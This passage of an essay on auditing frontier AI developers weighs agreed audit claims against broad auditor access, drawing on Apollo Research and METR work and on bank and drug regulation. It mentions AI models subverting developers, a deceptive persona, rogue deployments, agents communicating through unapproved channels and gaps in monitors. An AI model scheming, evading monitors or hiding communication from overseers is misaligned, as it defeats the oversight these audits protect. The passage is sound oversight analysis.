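Despite its complaint, Apollo Research favours agreeing in advance on what an audit must establish. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This builds on the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written safety cases.

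Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues developing a frontier model. The table shows what would disprove or support each claim.

| Claim | What could disprove it | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers | One training task that rewards subversion | A review of all the training tasks and how the developer rewarded them |
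| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | One attempt that evaluators can reproduce | Many varied tests, and reason to think the model did not just behave well because it recognised them |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | One attempt in the logs | Logs of all internal use, and a reliable way to search them |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | One realistic planted example that the monitors miss | A high detection rate on many planted examples |

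Committing to these claims prevents a developer from redefining success after seeing the results, and prevents the auditor from extending the search until it finds something embarrassing. It also makes different companies' results easier to compare. The claims also work as yes-or-no questions. Meinke told TechCrunch that companies should be able to say whether a model ever actively tried to undermine its own alignment training, and that the answer should be a clear no, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026). He added that outsiders currently have to rely on companies to check this carefully and report it truthfully, and that recent incidents had shown that companies do neither by default.

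Auditors can break a broad claim into smaller ones. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) splits the question of whether a company would notice misbehaving agents into six claims. The first three are that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the company can trust the monitors. The first would suit a minimal audit well, since a company could list its internal systems and show which ones have a monitor. The second needs experiments, because if a company has never had a rogue deployment, auditors can't tell from its logs whether its monitors would catch one.

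A short question can still require a lot of evidence to answer. One example is enough to disprove most of the claims in the table, but an auditor needs broad access to support any of them. This is why Apollo Research can ask for both a fixed list of claims and nearly unlimited access. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

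### What only open-ended reading found

The audits include several facts that no list of questions would have covered. METR asked about the deceptive persona because it had read about the persona in Anthropic's material. The investigators at OpenAI didn't know that they had mistaken an agent's name for a project phase, so they couldn't have asked about it. METR found the miscounted survey answer because it could compare Anthropic's summary with the results behind it. The vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring were new, so a question about known weaknesses would not have revealed them.

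Auditors who use a fixed list of questions can add one about each newly discovered fault before the next audit. METR's checklist for Anthropic resembled one it had used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5, so auditors already reuse their questions. After 2026, any sensible list will include a question about whether agents can communicate through channels the company hasn't approved. This catches faults that recur, but the first company to have a new fault still passes the audit. If its model is dangerous enough, adding the question afterwards may be too late.

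A catch-all question could help: "Do you know of anything else that would make a reasonable evaluator doubt this conclusion?" The developer would then do the open-ended search, since it has the records and the staff who know them, and it could be penalized for a false answer. METR's question about whistleblowers works in a similar way, because a single yes would show that some employee had noticed a problem, whatever the problem was. But the developer can report only what it has noticed. For example, OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face incident was still changing while the investigators were there.

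The evidence therefore supports fixing the claims in advance, but not the records that auditors may open to check them. The OpenAI investigation answered seven questions without settling any decision, and it would have been better if the claims had been agreed beforehand. Relying on records agreed in advance nearly made it fail, because the first two data sets left gaps that only further visits could fill.

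An audit could also let auditors add questions as they go, if they state how an answer could change the verdict. Haupt and Hitzig require the same justification for learning any fact. METR's question about the persona would be allowed, because a dangerous persona that survived into the finished model could undermine the claim that the model had no stable harmful goals. A question about how Anthropic filters its training data to make a model cheaper to run would not be allowed. The developer could challenge a request, but someone else would have to decide.

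### Broad access under a duty of secrecy

Governments already have another way to protect company secrets, which is to let inspectors see nearly everything and punish them for repeating it. Bank supervision in the United States works like this. The law lets examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs thoroughly, and the largest banks have examiners who work there all year. The examiners' reports and the bank's overall rating are confidential, and even the bank may not normally publish them. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers without permission commits a crime. For a year after leaving the job, a senior examiner can't take paid work at a bank they recently supervised.

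These rules address several of the problems in the AI audits. A bank can't withdraw silently when it expects a bad report, and it doesn't choose its examiners. An examiner who finds something odd can ask for more records without being invited to. The one-year rule also addresses the worry that staff will take secrets to a rival, though less completely than the restrictions Reuters describes. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that critics of the voluntary AI programmes set out their own conditions for embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in a September 2026 letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

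Broad access doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve disclosed this in its own review the following month and admitted that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. The warnings had been confidential, so depositors and investors couldn't respond to them. A minimal audit would have given the supervisors less information, but a published "no" might have been more effective than the confidential warnings.

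Secrecy rules also don't protect a supervisor's archive from theft. A supervisor can reduce this risk by reading sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking away only its own notes, as the investigators at OpenAI may have had to do in part. An AI supervisor would need more protection than a bank examiner, because a thief could run a stolen model.

Drug regulation combines fixed questions with broad access. A manufacturer normally has to state a trial's main question before the trial begins, so that it can't pick a flattering one afterwards, but American regulators also review the detailed results, including side effects that nobody was testing for. In a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, published in 2000, the main question was whether it caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older drug. A regulator that asked only that question would have received a truthful yes, without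 learning that 0.4% of the patients who took Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on the older drug.

The manufacturer argued that the older drug might have protected patients' hearts, and Vioxx stayed on the market until 2004, when another trial confirmed the danger. The regulator had seen the unexpected result but still had to decide what it meant. An AI overseer with broad access would face the same difficulty each time it found something like the deceptive persona, because it would have to judge whether the finding changed the decision without an agreed question to guide it.
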